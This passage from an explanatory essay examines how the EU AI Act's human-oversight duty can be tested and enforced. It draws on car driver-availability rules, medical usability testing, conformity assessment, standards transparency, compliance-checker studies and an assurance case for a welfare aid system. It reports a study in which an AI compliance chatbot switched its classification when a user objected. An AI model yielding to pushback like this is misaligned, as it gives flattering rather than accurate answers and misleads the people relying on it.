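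The UK list could still change. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, as of August the final guidance was expected that summer and a statutory code no earlier than 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so its wording will matter more than the guidance's.

### A driver who must be available

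UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, contains much more precise duties. These systems steer, brake and accelerate a car on motorways and similar roads. The first version of the regulation limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but must stay available to take over.

"Available" could have become as vague as "meaningful". The regulation instead ties it to signals that sensors can measure, and fixes what the car must do when they are missing:

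1. **Seat and belt.** If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over.
2. **Signs of availability.** At least two separate criteria must have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Blinking, a conscious head movement and the use of a control that only the driver can reach are examples. Otherwise the car warns the driver immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.
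3. **Escalation.** The transition demand has to become more insistent after 4 seconds at the latest.
4. **No response.** If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, though no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It normally slows down at no more than 4 metres per second squared and comes to a standstill. After a severe fault, it may start the manoeuvre at once.

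A tester can check each step on a closed track. She activates the system, unbuckles her seat belt and measures how long the car takes to issue the demand. In another run, she sits still with her eyes closed until the warning comes, ignores it, and records when the demand, escalation and manoeuvre begin. Two testers with the same car should get nearly the same times.

Unlike Article 14, the limits also let a reader calculate how long the car must be able to drive safely by itself. Suppose a driver falls asleep immediately after the car has registered two signs of availability, and the car uses the full time allowed at each step. The warning starts after 30 seconds, the transition demand after 45, and the manoeuvre after 55 at the earliest. At 130 km/h, the car covers almost two kilometres in that time. It then needs another 9 seconds and about 160 metres to stop.

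These tests show that the car responds correctly to the signals, but not that the signals identify a driver who can take over safely. Someone absorbed in a film also blinks and moves her head. The manufacturer must justify its choice of criteria with documented evidence. The regulation also requires the car's own screens to suspend other activities when the transition demand begins, though this doesn't stop the driver from using a handheld phone.

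The regulation also requires the car to log every transition demand with its cause, such as an unavailable driver or a technical fault, and to log how the driver deactivated the system, for instance by braking or steering. An investigator can therefore distinguish a driver who failed to respond from a car that never issued the demand. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require a comparable entry for a caseworker.

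A driver's role can also differ between functions of the same car. In an example by Baum and Laux, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, but chooses its route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, it brakes before anyone could react, so the driver can influence emergency braking only by adjusting settings beforehand. A single test of whether "the driver can intervene" would miss these differences. The aid office would make the same mistake if it tested whether an amount can be overridden and assumed that the result also applied to closing a file.

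### Medical devices tested with their users

Medical device makers have to show that people can use their devices safely. The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes the process, and 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what the agency expects from the final test, which it calls *human factors validation*.

The manufacturer first identifies the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all. For an insulin pump, one would be responding to a low blood sugar alarm. The manufacturer then divides the intended users into groups that differ in ways that matter, such as adults who wear the pump, parents who operate it for a child, and nurses.

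The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. They use the final version of the device in realistic conditions, with the noise, lighting and interruptions of normal use where these could matter. If real users would receive training, the participants receive the same kind, followed by a break so that they can forget some of it. The break can be as short as an hour for some devices, but others need a day or more. The test leader doesn't help. She watches every critical task, records errors, near misses and difficulties, and afterwards asks the participants what they think went wrong.

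There is no general pass mark, so if 14 of 15 nurses stop the pump correctly and one presses the wrong button, the manufacturer cannot simply report a 93 per cent success rate. It has to find out why the nurse pressed that button, what harm could follow and whether a better design would prevent it. It has to test again after an important design change.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. The FDA cites an experiment by Laura Faulkner, in which randomly drawn groups of 15 users found 97 per cent of a program's known usability problems on average, and the worst group found 90 per cent. Rare errors are harder to find. The chance of seeing an error at least once among *n* users is:

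*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Here *p* is the share of users who make the error. If 10 per cent make it, a test with 15 users has a 79 per cent chance of revealing it. If only 1 per cent make it, the chance falls to 14 per cent. The test is therefore more reliable for improving a design than for measuring how often people fail. Even if all 15 users succeed, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is at least about 82 per cent.

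### What can carry over to credit, hiring and welfare

Car makers and medical device makers can check human involvement more easily than a welfare office can. The driver has one task, to take over, and the moment she does so can be measured. The hazards are familiar, such as a collision or an overdose. The manufacturer knows who the users are and can usually say in advance what they should do. For example, everyone agrees that a pump alarm requires a response.

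A personnel manager who reviews a rejected applicant has no such certainty. Two experienced managers may disagree about the best candidate, and the company will never learn how the rejected one would have performed. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. The harm from a wrong decision may take years to appear. A numerical limit for this kind of work, such as a minimum review time, would be easy to enforce but could still fail to achieve its purpose.

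The procedures are easier to reuse than the numbers. Like the car, the aid system could react when signs of a review are missing. If the caseworker has not opened the payslip, the release service could hold the refusal and ask her to read the payslip. If she doesn't respond by the end of the day, the file could go to a colleague. These steps would stop refusals that nobody can have checked properly. They would not prove that she read the payslip, just as blinking doesn't prove that a driver is ready.

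The company can borrow the list of critical tasks and the test with representative users from medical device regulation. Its critical tasks would include noticing a misread payslip before a refusal goes out and stopping all refusals after a faulty update. The city has only eight caseworkers, so the company would have to recruit from several cities to get 15 per group. It should test the final screens with an ordinary caseload and investigate every serious error, including those that only one participant makes. If it also wants to estimate a detection rate, it needs a larger seeded-error test.

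Some welfare tasks are also closer to lane keeping than to hiring, because their results are either right or wrong. The company can set strict pass conditions for deciding whether an August payslip represents the whole year, or for whether the release service sends the caseworker's amount. But competent caseworkers may disagree about whether a family's unusual situation justifies an exception, so a tester can check only that the caseworker had the relevant facts, the authority to grant the exception and a reason for her decision.

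## Who decides whether the duty has been met, and on what evidence?

The company that builds the aid system is the first to decide whether its own tests are good enough. No authority approves the system before the city buys it. National authorities may examine it later, for example after a complaint, and a court may make the final decision.

### The company's own assessment

Before it sells the system, the company must compile technical documentation under Article 11 of the AI Act. Annex IV requires this to include an assessment of which oversight measures Article 14 requires, including technical measures that help the city interpret the output. The documentation must also include signed and dated test reports and the metrics the company used to measure compliance with the Act's relevant requirements. Annex IV names no metric for oversight, so one company might submit a seeded-error test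 and another a written argument about its override button.

The next step is the *conformity assessment*, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes Articles 9 to 15 as its core. Under Article 43, the type of system determines who carries it out:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III systems, including those for social aid, hiring and education | The provider |
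| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

For the aid system, the company follows a procedure called *internal control*. It checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plans for later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

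Suppose the company aimed for a detection rate of 80 per cent but measures only 62 per cent in its test. It can redesign the screen and test again, or it can lower the target to 60 per cent and write a justification. It can sign the declaration in either case, and at this stage nobody outside the company knows which it did.

A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It can demand further tests and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. This reduces the conflict of interest, although the provider still chooses and pays the body. But a notified body that assesses a face-recognition system before sale can't observe the people who will confirm the system's matches.

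### What inspectors can demand

A *market surveillance authority* is the national authority that checks products already on the market. Article 74 entitles it to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, as far as it needs them. It can obtain the source code only if it cannot judge conformity without the code, and if tests and documents have proved not to be enough. It can request logs from the company or the city, depending on who controls them. General EU law on market surveillance also provides for unannounced inspections, and the AI Act extends that law to deployers. An inspector could therefore watch a caseworker at work as well as read the company's test report.

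The city must also supply evidence. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and notify the authority of the results. The assessment must describe how the city implements the oversight measures, so the authority receives information about the social office as well as the product. A family that suspects a breach can complain to the authority under Article 85.

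If the system doesn't comply, the authority can order the company to correct it or take it off the market. Fines for breaching provider or deployer duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides whether and how much its own public authorities can be fined, so the city might pay nothing. It is too early to say how authorities will use these powers to enforce Article 14, since the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

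Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, doubts that inspection can show whether the duty has been met. He argues that Article 14 requires a capability, while a regulator can observe only procedures, such as whether somebody was assigned and trained. This goes too far, because an inspector can insert wrong proposals and see whether caseworkers catch them. But this test shows only how caseworkers perform under those conditions on that day.

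Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, looks to contracts for better evidence. A firm that sells expert work produced with AI could promise to pay if its human checking fails, and a firm with poor checkers could not afford that promise. For this to work, the payment has to compensate the client even though the client can't prove every failure:

*payment ≥ loss ÷ probability that the client can prove the failure*

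Suppose the city hires an outside firm to check proposals, each missed error costs the city 10,000 euros, and the city can prove fault in 40 per cent of cases. The firm would have to promise to pay the city at least 25,000 euros per proven failure. It would need enough capital to do so, and a court would have to enforce a sum two and a half times the actual loss. Many courts would reduce that sum as a penalty. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the preservation of human skill as a reason for a higher sum. His model is theoretical, and the payment would go to the city, not to the family that lost its flat.

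### The presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard would spare the company from having to justify its whole method itself. If the company follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities have to presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers (the *presumption of conformity*). A finished standard has no such effect until the Commission cites it. Using the standard is voluntary, and an authority can rebut the presumption. For example, an inspector who finds caseworkers approving everything unread could still object, but she would have to explain why a system built to the standard fails the law.

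The Commission has begun to cite standards under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the first published one, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's overview, says the presumption of conformity concerns Article 17, on quality management, so a company that follows EN 18286 would not gain a presumption for Article 14, on human oversight.

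The human-oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is at an earlier stage. DIN accepted comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. The drafting committee still has to deal with comments from all participating countries, national standards bodies have to approve the text, and the Commission has to assess and cite it. Until then, the draft can guide engineers but doesn't change the company's legal position. Providers of biometric systems have more at stake, because they cannot choose internal control without suitable harmonised standards or official substitutes.

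Much could depend on the final wording of the standard. If a short questionnaire were enough to satisfy its clause on testing for automation bias, a company that used one might benefit from the presumption without ever observing a caseworker at work. So it matters who writes the standard and whether outsiders can follow the discussion.

The work takes place in Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, objected that the committee publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that chairs mention at the start of each meeting. It added that participants share the minutes among themselves, and gave data protection and copyright as reasons for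 not releasing them. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

The European Ombudsman asked, when she opened her inquiry, who in the Commission would review the finished standards, by what criteria, and whether the Commission would replace deficient ones with its own specifications. She returned to the committee's papers in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it she points out that the Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Court has not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The complainant wants rules like those for the Commission's expert groups.

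On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission. Public minutes could show whether the committee rejected a stricter test for automation bias and who argued against it, though they would not in themselves improve the standard.

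### Checklists and experiments

Whether or not a standard exists, someone has to choose how to examine oversight. Langer and colleagues place the options on a scale from checklists to experiments with overseers. Their short position paper has no data of its own, but it sets out the choice clearly.

Checklists have practical advantages. Auditors already work with them, and a small company can complete one without hiring a psychologist. Two auditors who check whether a stop button exists will usually agree. A checklist also covers things an experiment may miss, such as whether anybody can stop the system when the head of the office is on holiday.

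An office can satisfy every item on a checklist without effective oversight. No checklist is complete, because each item can lead to more detailed ones. For example, "the overseer has received adequate training" leaves open how many hours she trained, on which errors and with what result. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat such a check, or whether signs of non-compliance should trigger one.

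Experiments measure how overseers perform, and they can compare two screen designs so the company knows which to build. However, they require expertise in research with people, and they take a lot of staff time. Even the realistic test with 14 errors per caseworker would take more than a fifth of the aid office's working time in a month. One experiment also rarely settles a question, and Langer and colleagues think some requirements may have to rest on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

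Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, so that an experiment could supplement a checklist that doesn't give a sufficiently clear result. But an office with excellent paperwork and careless approvals would get a clear result on the checklist and never be tested by experiment. It would be safer to choose the method according to the possible harm. The aid office could use a checklist for matters such as permissions and training records. If an essential item such as a working stop button were missing, it could stop there, because the failure would already be clear. For refusals and low awards, it would test the caseworkers' performance whatever the checklist shows.

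Under both methods, a provider can justify its arrangement after the event. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a provider could defend any of them in hindsight as the best possible. The company that lowered its target from 80 to 60 per cent would be an example. A simple protection is for the provider to deposit its dated pass criterion with an outside body before the test begins. The provider could still change the criterion, but an inspector would see the change.

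### Online compliance checkers

A small company may turn to a free online tool that promises to check compliance within minutes. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined how far such tools can be trusted. The researchers found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were public, reasonably popular and based on the final Act. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as model documentation. The researchers wrote six scenarios, including a CV-screening system and a spam filter, and ran each through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

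Ten of the 12 checkers covered the classification of high-risk systems, but only five covered human oversight. None of the six questionnaires that adapt their questions to earlier answers covered oversight, including one from the European Commission. Some of these tools are meant only to classify systems, so the omission is not a defect in them. It becomes a problem when a company takes a tool's report as proof that it has nothing left to do.

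The reports also gave little practical help. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a cautious expression such as "may" or "likely". Tao and colleagues cite rates of 13 to 23 per cent for collections of mostly scientific text, but concede that the comparison is rough because legal advice often has to be conditional. Words such as "must" and "should" appeared in 220 sentences, and 168 of these contained no specific instruction for the user.

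Some results were wrong. One checker classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected real-time biometric identification, although the ban covers only its use for law enforcement in public places. Given the same prompt, a chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its classification when the user objected. Tao and colleagues did not establish the correct legal answer for every output, so their study gives no overall error rate.

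None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. If the aid company ticks "yes" when asked whether overseers can override the output, the tool cannot detect that the payment file does not reflect the override. A user can also leave out facts or try again until the result is favourable. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend these checkers only for first orientation. They also want regulators and standards bodies to clarify what evidence an organisation should produce for duties such as human oversight.

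### From good evidence to a fulfilled duty

Even if the company tests the system carefully, reports its figures honestly and keeps complete records, an inspector has to infer from this evidence that the city's caseworkers can oversee the system effectively. There are several reasons to doubt that inference.

**There may be no agreed right answer.** Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. A detection rate makes no sense if experts can't agree which outputs are wrong. The company can reduce this problem by having three experienced caseworkers judge each test file independently. If they agree on 80 of 100 files, the tester can calculate a detection rate for those 80. For the other 20, the tester can only check the reasons given by the caseworker being tested. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weakest for those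 20 files, which may include the families who most need human judgement.

**Results may not hold elsewhere.** A test in one city covers only particular people, files and working hours. Langer and colleagues expect the required skills to differ between tasks as well, since watching a vehicle calls for long attention and credit scoring may call for training in ethics. Engineers deal with a similar problem by stating an operating range, such as the maximum pressure at which a buyer can safely run a pump. The company could likewise state that its result applies to trained caseworkers who have 12 minutes for each refusal and see the payslip on the screen. A second city that gives caseworkers five minutes would then know that it cannot rely on the result. The comparison has limits, though, because nobody has a full list of the conditions that affect a caseworker's attention.

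**A target can give the company and the city reasons to make the test easier.** If the authority accepted a detection rate of 80 per cent as proof, the company would have a reason to seed obvious errors, and the city would have a reason to warn its staff when the test begins. The remedy is to have the test set by people who don't benefit from a good result. An outside tester could draw errors from a confidential collection, renew it regularly and report the false override rate too. That costs money, and a collection used in many cities will eventually leak.

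**The evidence gets old.** If the city replaces a quarter of its caseworkers every year, only about 42 per cent of those who took the test will still be there after three years. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification of the system, but a change of staff does not modify the system, however much it affects oversight. The model changes too, and the company may not know about every change to its own product. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes providers who build on another firm's language model and remain responsible for the result, while the other firm keeps the details secret. The best answer is to give each piece of evidence an expiry condition. The test report would name the model version, the screen version and the people tested. A new caseworker would take the test before deciding refusals alone, and the company's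 contract with its supplier would require notice of every model update.

**The company cannot observe how the social office works.** It may have designed the system on the assumption that caseworkers have 12 minutes per refusal, and never learn that a hiring freeze has cut this to six. Article 72 requires the company to monitor the system after the sale, partly with data that deployers may provide. The contract can specify these data, for example the monthly caseload and the results of seeded tests, without caseworkers' names. An inspector can also compare the company's assumptions with the city's impact assessment. But neither the company nor the city has much reason to look closely. The city may prefer not to report its own staff shortage, and a company that learns of it may have to act against its customer. In such a case, an unannounced visit gives the inspector more reliable evidence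 than agreement between the company's documents and the city's.

### Humanwashing and blame

Wilson and colleagues accuse organisations of mentioning human oversight mainly because it sounds reassuring. They call this *humanwashing*, after "greenwashing", in which companies advertise their environmental virtues and keep quiet about the harm they do.

Wilson and colleagues mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". In control engineering, the loop is real because sensors send information to a controller, which sends commands back to the machine. A decision about social aid has no comparable path back to its sources, so nobody can tell from the phrase what the human does. They would ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether any work shows that effect. If there is none, they suspect humanwashing.

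They also describe a legal incentive for providers to add a human role in name only. The EU's planned directive on AI liability would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

If an organisation can use oversight to avoid responsibility, as Green objected, the blame may fall on the overseer instead. Suppose caseworker 5 approves a wrong refusal at 14:22. The company can truthfully say that the override button worked, and the city that a trained official made the decision. The record names only the caseworker, who had 7.2 minutes for the file.

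This charge has a good legal answer, because Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the provider and the deployer, and the caseworker is neither. She also isn't morally responsible, on Sterz and colleagues' account, if she could not have discovered the error. A record that includes her caseload and what her screen displayed may even protect her. But her manager can still reprimand her, and the city may be tempted to treat the reprimand as the solution.

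An inspector can test the charge in a particular office by taking the last 20 wrong refusals that came to light and listing what the city changed after each. If all 20 led to a talk with the caseworker and none led to a change in the screen, the caseload or the model, the oversight mainly serves to provide someone to blame. Wilson and colleagues present no data on how many offices would fail this test.

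### An assurance case for the aid system

The evidence for the aid system is spread across test reports, rosters, proofs and logs. An *assurance case* brings it together in one argument. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and lists the known doubts. Safety engineers use the method for railways, nuclear plants and other hazardous systems.

The main claim in the example is that the city's caseworkers can effectively oversee version 3.2 of the system under the stated working conditions. The argument is that they can prevent a wrong decision if they see the necessary facts, have the time and authority to act on them, notice the error, and enter a correction that takes effect. They must also be able to stop the system, and all this must remain true after the test. With invented results, the case could look like this:

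| Claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the facts needed to find an error. | Testers compared the screen with the documents in 200 files. | The sample may lack unusual documents. |
| Caseworkers have enough time and real authority. | Rosters, written right to override, confidential interviews | A manager may discourage overrides orally. |
| Caseworkers notice and correct wrong proposals in daily work. | They corrected 172 of 200 seeded errors. | They may have been more careful than usual, and the errors may have been easier than real ones. |
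| A correction takes effect. | Model checking, override tests, comparison with bank records | An accountant can enter payments by hand. |
| A person can stop the system safely. | Ten stop drills, including two with the server down | The drills took place during office hours. |
| The evidence remains valid. | List of versions, rule for retesting new staff | Working conditions can worsen between tests. |

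The claim that caseworkers notice and correct wrong proposals in daily work is still the weakest, and the share of errors corrected depends mostly on it. Suppose the screen shows the necessary facts in 99 per cent of files, caseworkers correct 86 per cent of the errors they could see, and 99.9 per cent of corrections take effect. If these steps are independent, the office corrects about 85 per cent of wrong proposals (0.99 × 0.86 × 0.999). Perfect software would raise this only to 86 per cent.

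Caseworkers corrected 172 of the 200 errors in the test, or 86 per cent, so the true rate under test conditions is probably between about 80 and 90 per cent. The range is somewhat wider if caseworkers differ a lot from one another. It is less certain that they correct as large a share of errors in daily work. At the usual error rate, about 150 of the 3,000 refusals and low awards proposed each month are wrong. Caseworkers would leave 21 of these uncorrected at a correction rate of 86 per cent, and 60 at a rate of 60 per cent.

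The office can compare the seeded test with a blind re-examination of past decisions. If both give similar rates, the claim becomes more credible. If the re-examination finds that caseworkers corrected only 15 of 25 real errors, the office should report the lower figure in the assurance case and look for the reason.

An assurance case can also be flawed as a whole, because the people who write it usually want the system to pass. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official inquiry found that its safety case had been largely a paperwork exercise by people who assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The column of known doubts offers some protection if someone outside the company can add to it. For example, the city's staff council could record there that caseworkers skip the payslip on Fridays, when the caseload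 is highest, and the company would have to answer with evidence.

Even if nobody disputed any of the entries, an inspector would have to decide whether leaving 21 decisions a month uncorrected is compatible with overseeing the system "effectively". The company can explain why it accepts that number, what it would cost to reduce it, and how quickly families can get a wrong decision reversed. The authority may disagree with the company, and the courts can overrule both.
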